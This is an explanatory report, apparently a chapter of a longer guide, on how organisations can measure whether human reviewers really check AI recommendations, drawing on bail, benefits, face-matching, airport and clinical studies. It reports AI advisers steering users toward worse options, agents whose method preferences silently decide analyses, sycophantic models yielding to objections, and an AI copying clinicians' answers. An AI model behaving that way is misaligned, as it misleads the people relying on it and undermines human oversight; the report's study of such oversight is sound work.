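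Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that these advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. At least three quarters of users still called the advisers helpful. The participants were ordinary people rating their preferences, so these figures can't be compared directly with the analysts' 72 points. The results suggest, though, that advice can move people even when one option is clearly better.

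### The analysts who worked without AI

Eleven more analysts did the same task without the agent. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious errors of method or coding in 6 of the 11 analyses done without the agent (55 percent) and 3 of the 50 done with it (6 percent). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

The 11 analysts had chosen to work without AI, so this comparison, unlike the rest of the trial, was not randomized. They may have been less skilled, less familiar with current tools or less interested. With so few of them, the true error rate for such analysts could plausibly be anywhere from about 23 to 83 percent. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap between the groups, but differences between the people in them could explain much of it.

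In another small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data-science test that a major American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they completed less of the test.

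The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have both delegated more and made more mistakes. The two studies are compatible either way, because an agent might prevent many coding errors on average and still leave its heaviest users unable to spot the errors it makes.

### Deference when no option is wrong

The analysts weren't over-relying on the agent, because none of its recommendations on method should have been rejected. An analyst who has no reason to prefer one sound method over another loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion, and saves time.

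An analyst's own judgment, the alternative to the agent's preferences, can also be biased. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) revisits a project in which many teams of social scientists used the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. An earlier reanalysis of that project found that researchers' own beliefs about the question were a major reason their results differed. Those beliefs affected eight choices in the analysis, such as which countries and survey years to include. When the new study gave two AI agents an anti-immigration belief, neither agent's average result shifted detectably. An analyst who defers to such an agent might be replacing a personal bias with something more neutral.

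Still, one reason to worry is that small choices in an analysis add up. Four choices with two options each make 16 possible analyses. If eight of them put the advisory service above the board's threshold and eight put it below, whoever controls the agent's preferences can get either answer without any false statement or faulty calculation for a reviewer to find.

Another reason is that many people use the same agent. If ten teams studied the service independently, they might split five to five, and the board would learn that the answer depends on the assumptions. If all ten used an agent with the same preferences, eight might recommend expansion. The board could easily mistake this agreement for strong evidence, though it would mostly reflect one shared set of assumptions. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in AI safety reviews meant to be independent.

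The board also believes it is getting an expert's judgement. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In this trial, the coin toss determined most of those choices.

The analyst's fault therefore lies more in what she tells the board than in accepting the suggestion. She could run all 16 analyses, which takes a computer little time, and report that eight favour expansion and eight don't. The agent's preference would then hardly matter. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner similarly wants to know how its conclusions would change under the alternatives.

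### Judges who did and did not see a risk score

An office can't assign recommendations at random when one of them might wrongly deprive someone of benefits or freedom. It can more easily randomise whether the decision-maker sees the advice. Imai, Ben-Michael and colleagues studied such an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signature bond, which needs no deposit.

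The advice came from the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risk that a person will fail to appear in court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A set of rules combines the scores with other considerations into a recommendation, which the judge can accept, modify or ignore. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, which made it essentially random whether the judge received the assessment. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident.

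Providing the assessment had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. The later analysis in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that it also did not significantly improve their accuracy in deciding when to impose cash bail.

The experiment identifies the effect of seeing the assessment compared with not seeing it. The flip rate compares one recommendation with the opposite one, and it can be large even when the overall effect is small. Suppose caseworkers without a tool approve 50 percent of close claims. With the tool, they approve 90 percent of those it recommends approving and 15 percent of those it recommends refusing, so the flip rate is 0.75. If the tool makes each recommendation equally often, the overall approval rate rises only to 52.5 percent, because the increase after one recommendation nearly cancels out the decrease after the other.

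To avoid this mistake, researchers can compare how often decisions match the recommendation in each group. This is possible in Dane County because the assessment's recommendation is also known for cases in which the judge never saw it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* sets out both comparisons. Agreement among judges who didn't see the recommendation reflects shared evidence. Any additional agreement among those who did see it is the effect of the advice. In the two benefits offices, that effect would be 20 percentage points.

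According to *Triage Score* (2026), researchers in a related trial across four Utah counties randomised by defendant, so that someone arrested several times stayed in the same group throughout. This prevents a judge from seeing a person's score in one case and remembering it in a later case where it is supposed to be hidden.

Utah's judges used only files, viewed through an online system, to make the first decision about release, so the researchers could see everything the judges saw. At a live hearing, a judge may also react to a defendant's manner or a lawyer's tone, which wouldn't be in the files. Researchers with complete files can more plausibly compare similar cases, even without randomisation. Many benefits offices also work from files and could keep a copy of what was on the caseworker's screen.

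The size of the effect can depend on how researchers run the experiment. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges who responded more or less strongly to the assessment, and examined how this changed the estimated effect. Judges may also apply the tool's reasoning to cases where they don't see its scores, which would hide some of its influence.

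Influence can also change over time. Staff may follow a new tool closely for a few months and then return to their old habits, or check it carefully at first and stop once they trust it. In either case, the office would draw the wrong conclusion from a three-month trial. It could track the trend with little disruption by hiding the recommendation in 2 percent of files for as long as the tool is in use.

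### Cases just above and below a cut-off

Some tools turn a score into a recommendation at a fixed cutoff, which makes the recommendation close to random for cases near the cutoff. Suppose a tool scores claims from 0 to 100 and recommends refusing any below 50. Claims that score 49 and 50 are nearly alike, but they get opposite recommendations. If staff approve 80 percent of the claims just above the cutoff and 30 percent of those just below it, the recommendation changes the approval rate by about 50 percentage points.

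An office can calculate this from its existing records, without asking for first verdicts or hiding anything, but it needs a fair number of claims near the line. With 100 claims on each side, the estimate of 50 points could be off by about 12 in either direction.

The comparison is valid only if the claims on either side of the line are alike. A caseworker who fills in the tool's questionnaire, as police officers do for VioGén in Spain, might change an answer to lift a deserving claim from 49 to 51. The claims just above the line would then be better than those just below it, and staff would approve more of them for that reason. The office must also check that nothing else changes at 50. If refusals need a manager's signature only below that score, the comparison measures the combined effect of the signature rule and the recommendation.

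Even a valid result applies only to claims near the cutoff, where the evidence tends to be most balanced and a caseworker has the least reason to resist the recommendation. A flip rate of 0.5 among those claims is weak evidence of how she would treat a recommendation to refuse a claim that plainly qualifies.

### A measure based on entropy

Where no experiment or cut-off exists, an office can at least calculate how well the recommendations predict the decisions. Douer and Meyer propose a measure of this kind in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018). It uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. For a yes-or-no decision with probability p of a yes, the entropy in bits is

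H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 when yes and no are equally likely and 0 when the outcome is certain. In its simplest form, the human contribution is

H(decision | advice) ÷ H(decision),

which is the share of the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the advice. If staff always follow the tool, knowing its recommendation removes all the uncertainty and the human contribution is 0. If the decisions have no statistical connection with the recommendations, the contribution is 1.

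Consider a tool that recommends approval and refusal equally often, and staff who override 4 percent of each. Decisions are then also split evenly, so H(decision) is 1. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 96 percent certainty, which leaves

−0.04 × log₂(0.04) − 0.96 × log₂(0.96) ≈ 0.24.

The human contribution is therefore about 0.24. Entropy rises steeply when outcomes stop being certain, so a few overrides raise the score a lot, and it shouldn't be read as the share of claims that staff decided. In the coin-flip trial, analysts followed the agent 86 percent of the time, and the agent's preference settled about 72 percent of their choices. Their score would still be about 0.58 if they chose the two options equally often.

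The measure's main weakness is that it counts agreement as deference. The table compares three reviewers using the same tool.

| Reviewer | Decisions that differ from the recommendation | Entropy measure | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the recommendation but usually reaches the same answer | 4% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Follows the recommendation except for a random 4% | 4% | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Tosses a coin for every claim | 50% | 1 | 0 |

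The first reviewer, who decides every claim herself, gets the same score as the second, who decides almost none. The third reviewer gets a perfect score by ignoring both the tool and the file.

Douer and Meyer could fairly reply that they set out to measure a person's unique contribution, meaning what the person adds beyond the automation. By that standard the first reviewer does contribute little, since the office would get nearly the same decisions without her. This helps in deciding where to assign staff, but it doesn't show whether she would catch the tool's mistakes if it started making more of them.

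The calculation also assumes that the tool and the people using it behave consistently throughout the period. If the software were updated halfway through the year, or a reviewer gradually stopped reading the files, the result would combine periods of different behavior into one number. An office could still apply the measure to old records to find reviewers whose decisions can be predicted almost perfectly from the tool's recommendations, and then hide the recommendation in some of their cases to find out why.

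## Checking whether a review took place

An office often has to judge its reviewers before it knows whether their decisions were right. A claimant may appeal against a wrong refusal a year later, or never. In the meantime, the office can examine the review itself by checking how long the reviewer spent on a file, what she opened and what she wrote. It can also have a colleague decide the same case, or plant a mistake and see whether the reviewer catches it.

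### Time per case

At 300 words a minute, a quick reader needs ten minutes to read a benefits file of 3,000 words, so a caseworker who accepts the recommendation after 40 seconds hasn't read the whole file. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each denial, which is also too short for a proper review. A long time is much weaker evidence that a review took place, since the file may have been open on the caseworker's screen while she was at lunch.

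The minimum time for a review depends on the task. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites studies in which people under no time pressure took five or six seconds to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. The paper's own experiment suggests that having enough time doesn't guarantee a good check. In it, 129 people compared pairs of faces that disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. For each pair, they gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face-recognition system and then gave a final answer. On the 6 of 78 pairs where the system was deliberately made wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw the verdict, even when they had had ten seconds to look.

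Average review times can mislead too. A caseworker who spends 30 minutes on each of 10 files and 10 seconds on each of the other 90 averages just over three minutes, about the same as a colleague who spends three minutes on every file. Counting the files that took less than a minimum review time is more informative. An experienced caseworker may need to read only two pages out of twelve, so the office should set the minimum by timing competent people who decide similar files without the recommendation. It should not make the minimum a target, because staff can meet it by leaving files open.

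### What the reviewer opened and wrote

Most case-management software can log which documents a person opened and when. In the two benefits offices, 60 documents arrived after the AI's recommendation, and a caseworker who never opened a particular document can't have used it.

The log also helps to explain a bad result. If Office B's staff opened only 10 of the 60 late documents, their manager should get them to check the documents. If they opened 55 and still followed the AI, they need help judging what they read. But staff can open a document without reading it, and the log may not show evidence that reached the caseworker another way, such as by phone.

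Written reasons can show that someone went beyond the AI's output. If a caseworker writes that the March payslip names a second employer, and the AI's draft didn't mention this, she probably found it in the file. The office has to compare the content of the reasons with the draft, not just the wording, because people may repeat an AI's arguments as their own, as most analysts in the coin-flip trial did.

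Reasons that add nothing to the draft are weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer has nothing to add when the draft already lists every relevant fact. Reasons that do add something don't prove that a review took place, since a careless reviewer can copy an irrelevant detail from the file or ask a chatbot to write them. For a random sample of files, the office could instead ask the reviewer for a fact found only in the file, such as the date of the latest payslip.

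### Differences between reviewers

If an office assigns claims at random, its reviewers get about equally difficult work, and their override rates should differ only by chance. With 1,000 claims each and an average rate of 4 percent, most reviewers would override between 28 and 52 recommendations. If one overrides 3 and another 110, the result of a claim depends partly on who reviews it. The difference doesn't show which of them is the better reviewer. Similar rates don't show that reviews took place either, because reviewers who approve every recommendation all have an override rate of zero.

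Research on face recognition suggests how much reviewers can differ. Police forces and passport offices use software that proposes matches between photographs, which a person then checks. Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues (*The influence of face recognition ability and race*, 2026) gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face-recognition ability and compared their judgements of similarity with those of six systems. Ability varied widely. According to Roddel (*Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?*, 2026), people who were better at recognising faces agreed with the software at least 15 percent more often, depending on the system.

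The study compared judgements of similarity, so it doesn't measure how many false matches a reviewer would catch. But it does support Dobolyi's point, reported in *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (CU Boulder Today, 2026), that an organisation needs to measure the person's performance as well as the software's.

*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether people catch a system's errors. In the first experiment, 94 people compared faces with help from a system that was right about 93 percent of the time. When the system was wrong, they did worse than people who had no help. As a group they never beat the system, but between 30 and 40 of them did in each version of the task. Some of those may have been lucky, since each version had only 48 pairs of faces and the system was wrong on just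 three or four.

Job titles and experience are poor guides to ability. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that officers accepted 14 percent of "fraudulent" photos. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to how long they had done the job or how much training they had received. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of possible matches that software had picked from a passport database. Officers who checked such lists at work did no better than untrained people. Seven specialist examiners did 20 percentage points better, which may reflect how their employer chose them as much as how it trained them.

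### Blind second review

In a blind second review, a colleague decides the case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. The office should sample accepted recommendations as well as overrides, because any rubber-stamping is among the acceptances. Gaube and colleagues give a senior radiologist who audits other doctors' decisions as one example of oversight. If she can see those decisions, they may influence her own reading.

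Suppose the second reviewers in the two benefits offices are as accurate as staff working alone, and their mistakes have no connection with those of the first reviewers. They would produce these results:

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides that a second reviewer would support | 27 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Accepted recommendations that a second reviewer would reject | 22% | 24% |

Overrides clearly distinguish the offices, but acceptances barely do. When second reviewers object to an accepted recommendation, they are usually the ones who are mistaken (about 170 of 213 objections in Office A), so someone with more time or expertise has to settle the disagreements.

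Even experts who made no errors would need a large sample to tell the two offices apart. They would find 6.5 percent of the accepted recommendations wrong in Office A and 10 percent in Office B. If they checked 100 from each office, about one time in five the sample wouldn't show Office B to be worse. Reviewing acceptances is still worthwhile because it reveals what kinds of mistakes get through.

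The main danger is that both reviewers miss the same things. If both learned in training to overlook income from a second job, they will agree and both be wrong.

### Seeded errors at airports

Airport security has the best-established method of testing reviewers with planted errors. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. According to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, the machine does this to between 1 and 4 percent of bags, and the screener, the officer who looks at the images, doesn't know which.

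A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it had inserted a fake image. If it had, she examines the image of the bag again without the fake. If it hadn't, staff inspect the bag itself. According to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005), a screener who misses a fake also gets a message. The machine records every hit and miss, and the EU requires extra training for screeners who score too low.

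An ordinary fake threat tests whether a screener can find a threat without help, but a benefits office needs to know whether its staff will reject bad advice. A test plan by Maguire and Dunn for a US baggage scanner is closer to what the office needs, because the scanner raised its own alarms and screeners had to distinguish real threats from harmless bags that set it off.

To seed errors in its own work, the office could take closed claims where experts agree on the right answer and check that each file contains the evidence for it. It would change the names and dates, attach a recommendation opposite to the right answer with the kind of explanation the tool normally gives, and mix these files into the day's work. It would then record the caseworker's decision, prevent it from being issued, and tell her afterwards about any errors she missed.

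Suppose staff review 50 seeded errors and catch 10. The estimated catch rate, p, is 10/50 = 20 percent. With n tests, a 95 percent interval for the true rate is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96.

This gives 0.221 ± 0.109, or roughly 11 to 33 percent, so the office can be fairly confident that its staff miss at least two thirds of errors like these.

The results are much less informative about individuals. If five caseworkers each had 10 of the 50 tests, the interval for one who caught 2 would run from 6 to 51 percent. Buser and colleagues used 1.2 million tests of 728 screeners at a European airport to measure reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them. Psychologists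 recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 for scores that have consequences for the person tested, and reaching that level took 214 tests on average.

Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command in Claude Code was also a seeded-error test. It planted only one command per tester, so it gave a precise catch rate for the group but could not assess individual testers.

### How seeded errors mislead

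Tests on closed claims take time away from live ones. If 3 percent of files are tests and each takes 20 minutes, an office spends about ten hours on them for every 1,000 files. Planting a wrong recommendation in a live claim avoids the extra files, but someone could lose their benefits if the office failed to stop the decision.

Immediate feedback can also lead people to overlook real problems. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it contains no fake threat. A caseworker might likewise drop a good objection to a recommendation after learning that the recommendation isn't a test. The office should tell her whether it was a test only after she has made her final decision.

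Staff may also learn to spot the tests. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and judged that 34 percent looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images in which the machine had added a threat to loose items in a tray, but only 8 percent of those in which it had added a threat to a bag.

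If staff recognise a third of the tests and catch all of those, but only 20 percent of the rest, their measured catch rate is 47 percent. Repeating tests inflates the measured rate further. Buser and colleagues found that screeners' scores rose over four years, but couldn't tell how much of the rise came from skill and how much from familiarity with the pictures.

Seeded errors can be too easy to catch even if nobody recognises them as tests. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items, a lower share than for the fake images. Screeners who did well on the fakes also tended to do well in the covert tests, so scores on the fakes were useful for comparing screeners but overstated how many real threats they would find.

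An office could make its tests harder by reusing the tool's past mistakes, though mistakes that someone has already noticed may be easier to catch than those nobody has. Hua and colleagues instead planted their errors on the pairs of faces that were hardest for a real system to classify.

How often errors appear may matter too, because people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In the experiment with lists of passport photos, half of the lists contained a match, far more than in real fraud checks. Kokje and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy when only 5 or 10 percent of their pairs showed two different people, although participants became more willing to answer "same person". Those conditions had only two and four such pairs, so they were a weak test. It seems wise to keep seeded errors rare.

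### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault once tested reviewers in this way by accident. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on county records. It labelled the most serious cases mandatory investigations, which workers could drop only with a supervisor's approval.

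The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some of the records as zeros. Most of the scores were still right or nearly right, but some were much too low or too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and compared how workers had responded to the correct and incorrect ones.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases that carried the mandatory label and 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake, so they were less likely to follow the label when it was wrong. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others.

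The investigations suggest that the workers chose well. In that score range, the county went on to provide services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they investigated these cases about as often as cases with correct scores.

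This is strong evidence that the workers looked at more than the score. It is weaker evidence of how much the score influenced them, because someone who ignored it would also have investigated the more serious cases more often. The workers did change what they investigated after the tool was introduced. They investigated 71 percent of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58 percent.

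The accident avoided the usual problems with seeded errors, since nobody had designed the wrong scores and they appeared in real cases. But workers were well placed to catch these errors, because the fault affected the tool's copy of the records and they could still open the correct ones. They had also learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A mistake in how the tool weighed correct records would have been harder for workers to see. The study would have missed it too, because a score counted as right if it matched what the tool would have produced from correct data.

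### Telling the two offices apart

Time per case might not separate Office A from Office B, since Office B's staff could spend just as long reading the wrong documents. The offices' override rates are the same, but they differ clearly on seeded errors and on blind review of the overrides. If the seeded errors are as hard to catch as the AI's real ones, 50 of them would give these results on average:

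| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 19 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 95% interval for the catch rate | 26–52% | 1–13% |
| Overrides that a blind second reviewer would support | 27 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

Using both checks also shows whether the seeded errors are realistic. If the office knows roughly how often the AI is wrong, the catch rate predicts how many of the overrides should be right:

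share of overrides that are right = catch rate × AI's error rate ÷ override rate.

For Office A this is 0.38 × 0.10 ÷ 0.04 = 95 percent, which is correct. Now suppose Office B's staff learn to recognise the tests and catch 20 of the 50. On the tests alone, they would look slightly better than Office A's staff. But if they really caught 40 percent of errors, all 40 of their overrides would be right, and second reviewers would support about 28. The reviewers support only 10, so the manager should suspect that the tests overstate the catch rate.

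The two checks add 90 reviews per 1,000 claims. Once they show that the problem is in Office B, the log of late documents can show whether its staff don't open the evidence or open it but don't use it.

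## How the AI's way of advising changes what people accept

An AI tool that recommends refusing a claim can give its recommendation in a single line, add a page of reasons, or wait until the caseworker has entered her own verdict. She may accept the same recommendation more readily in one form than in another. Developers can usually change the form of advice more easily than employers can change caseloads or how they assign blame. A good change helps people reject bad advice without making them reject more good advice.

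### One recommendation or a case for each option

Someone who hears only the arguments for one option has to think of the opposing arguments herself. In the coin-flip trial, analysts heard the agent's best case for one of two sound methods, and most of them accepted that method.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested one-sided advice on a choice between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. Switching the chatbot's recommendation therefore changed about 50 decisions in 100. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when participants learned that a bank provided it and had an interest in their choice.

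A warning about an adviser's motives gives people a reason to doubt the advice, but it doesn't tell them what is wrong with it. An adviser that made the case for each fund would give them that information. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that before taking a consequential step, an AI agent could offer several options to choose from instead of one to approve.

Another design breaks an analysis into steps and assumptions that the user can edit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on protecting people from manipulative chatbots, cites research in which this made users better at checking and steering the results. In the farming analysis, this design might have listed "productivity means yield per hectare" as an assumption. An analyst who hadn't thought about other definitions would then at least have seen that there was a choice.

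### Stated confidence

An AI tool that shows its confidence in each recommendation can help people choose which cases to decide themselves. Suppose the AI in the two benefits offices marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and is right about 120 of those and 780 of the other 800. If staff are right about 80 percent of the uncertain claims, they can decide all 200 themselves, accept the other recommendations, and get 160 + 780 = 940 claims right. They would get 900 right by accepting every recommendation.

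The gain depends on the tool marking the claims it is more likely to get wrong. If it marked 200 claims at random, it would get about 180 of them right and the staff would get about 160, so having the staff decide those claims would lower the total number of correct decisions to 880.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler disclosure, the AI's overall quality. Participants read transcripts from a game show and judged who was lying. When they relied on a poor AI adviser without knowing how poor it was, they did worse than they could have done alone. Their accuracy recovered once they learned how effective the AI was.

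Telling people a tool's overall accuracy can protect them from a bad tool, but it helps less with a good one because an overall figure doesn't show which recommendations to doubt.

### Explanations

Explanations can help people check an AI's recommendations, but *AI Watchdog* cites evidence that they can make people more likely to accept even incorrect ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem independently.

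Suppose a tool recommends refusing a claim because the March payslip shows an income above the limit. The caseworker can check this by opening the payslip. If the tool's reason is instead that the claimant's profile resembles those of ineligible people, she has to assess the whole claim to tell whether the recommendation is right. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, she spends five minutes checking for every mistake when each check takes 30 seconds, and 100 minutes when each check takes ten minutes. Spatola adds that people also need an incentive to examine the output.

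Some designers show only part of the AI's solution so that people have to work out the rest. In one experiment that *AI Watchdog* describes, partial solutions reduced reliance on incorrect answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This fits the idea that the effort of checking matters, since a mistake is easier to find when every step is visible.

Even a complete explanation covers only the information the tool used, so in the benefits offices it would leave out the 60 late documents. Showing staff there the date of the last document the tool processed would be more useful than a longer explanation.

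### Deciding before seeing the advice

To prevent anchoring on the AI's answer, an office can ask people for their own verdict first. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance. Other forms delay the advice or show it only on request. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, and *AI Watchdog* describes it as more reliable than explanations in one-off decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend recording the person's view first, but they acknowledge early evidence that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

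Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing techniques failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. They failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested the technique with 48 physicians, who classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers cut the AI's reliability from 90 percent to 60, then to 50, and finally to 0, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 percent to about 58. Only 12.5 percent of the physicians volunteered that the system had deteriorated, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly.

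One group gave its own answer before seeing the AI's. Answering first didn't improve performance. In the final block, that group was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

The physicians did not always follow the AI's advice. In the final block, the AI was wrong every time, so each correct answer meant rejecting its advice, and the physicians did that in more than half the cases. In the first block, the AI was right 90 percent of the time and the physicians did worse, so they must have rejected some good advice.

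It is also hard to tell how many of the final mistakes came from deference, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which could have confused a physician working alone. The study covered one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so abruptly. With only 48 physicians, the difference between 52 and 65 percent could be partly due to chance. The researchers call the results initial evidence.

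Another trial in the same journal in 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared the two orders directly. Seventy clinicians diagnosed written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, and others gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then produced a table comparing the two analyses and criticising each diagnosis.

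| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, a statistically significant difference.

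This doesn't show that seeing the AI first improves judgement, because the AI scored higher than the clinicians, and anything that made them follow it more would tend to raise their scores, as Schoeffer and colleagues' formula predicts. But following the AI more can't explain the heart-sound result, where the group that saw the AI first also did better in the block where the AI was always wrong.

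The studies differ too much to establish when it helps people to decide before seeing the AI's advice. An initial judgment can protect someone from bad advice only if it is reasonably good and she is willing to defend it. People who can judge the case but would otherwise just glance at the AI's answer have the most to gain. A physician who can't interpret a heart sound, for example, gains little by committing to a guess.

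### When the user disagrees

Asking for a person's view first can also change the AI's advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but when clinicians went first, their answers were already in the conversation. Among 29 cases examined from each group, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when the clinician had gone first, and in 3 percent when the AI had. The AI had apparently copied from the clinician, so its agreement was much weaker evidence than an independent second opinion. A developer could avoid this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the person's answer.

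The same problem arises when someone objects to a recommendation. Language models often agree too readily with users, which is known as sycophancy. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which sycophantic models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did, and in which people preferred and trusted those models more.

Suppose staff at the benefits offices object to the AI's recommendation on all 240 claims where they disagree with it, and then accept whatever it recommends in response.

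| After an objection, the AI | Disputed claims decided correctly | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always changes its recommendation | 70 | 800 |
| Never changes it | 170 | 900 |
| Changes 60 of the 70 wrong ones and 17 of the 170 right ones | 213 | 943 |

With an AI that always yields, the office makes the same 800 correct decisions as it would without one, although staff may now think that a second adviser has confirmed their view. With an AI that never yields, objecting is pointless. The third AI is useful because its response depends on whether the objection is good. For example, it might change its recommendation when a caseworker points to a new payslip, but keep it when she only says that she disagrees.

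Developers therefore need to test an AI with good and bad objections separately, rather than only measuring how often it changes its answer under pressure.

### The label "AI"

Researchers can isolate the effect of the label by giving people the same advice and varying only who supposedly wrote it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, attributed to either a colleague or an algorithm.

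The suggested mark of 5 was always wrong. In the harsh version the pupil had four correct answers and deserved 8, while in the lenient version the pupil had one and deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off in either version.

| Average distance from the fair mark | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an algorithm's |
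|---|---|---|
| Suggested mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Suggested mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an algorithm had assigned them. The simple averages differ by about 14 percent. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the estimated gap is 0.30 points, or 22 percent. For lenient marks, the difference was not statistically significant.

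Under either label, these overseers moved the average mark some way towards the fair one, and they neither always deferred to the AI nor always distrusted it. On average, they said they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils at all, which didn't match their deference. The extra deference to harsh AI marks appeared among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, though the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

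Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh marks because they saw the strict algorithm as competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and teachers rated human graders as more able in both versions. The experiment also had no group without a suggested mark, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion. Finally, the teachers were given a list of which answers were right, which graders seldom have in practice.

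Other studies of labels disagree about whether people are influenced more by human or AI advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which doctors on a medical school's internal medicine faculty followed recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought a specialist or an AI had written them. In Spatola's experiments, human expertise influenced people more than algorithmic expertise did. Greubel and colleagues found the opposite for investment advice, but their human advisers wrote their own messages, so the difference may be due to the chatbot's better arguments rather than the label.

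Labelling a recommendation "generated by AI" therefore seems to have no reliable general effect, and it is a poor way to make staff check the recommendation. The Greek result suggests that if caseworkers resemble the teachers, they may catch wrong approvals but miss wrong refusals. Seeded-error tests should therefore include both kinds of error, with the results reported separately.

### When people treat the AI as an authority

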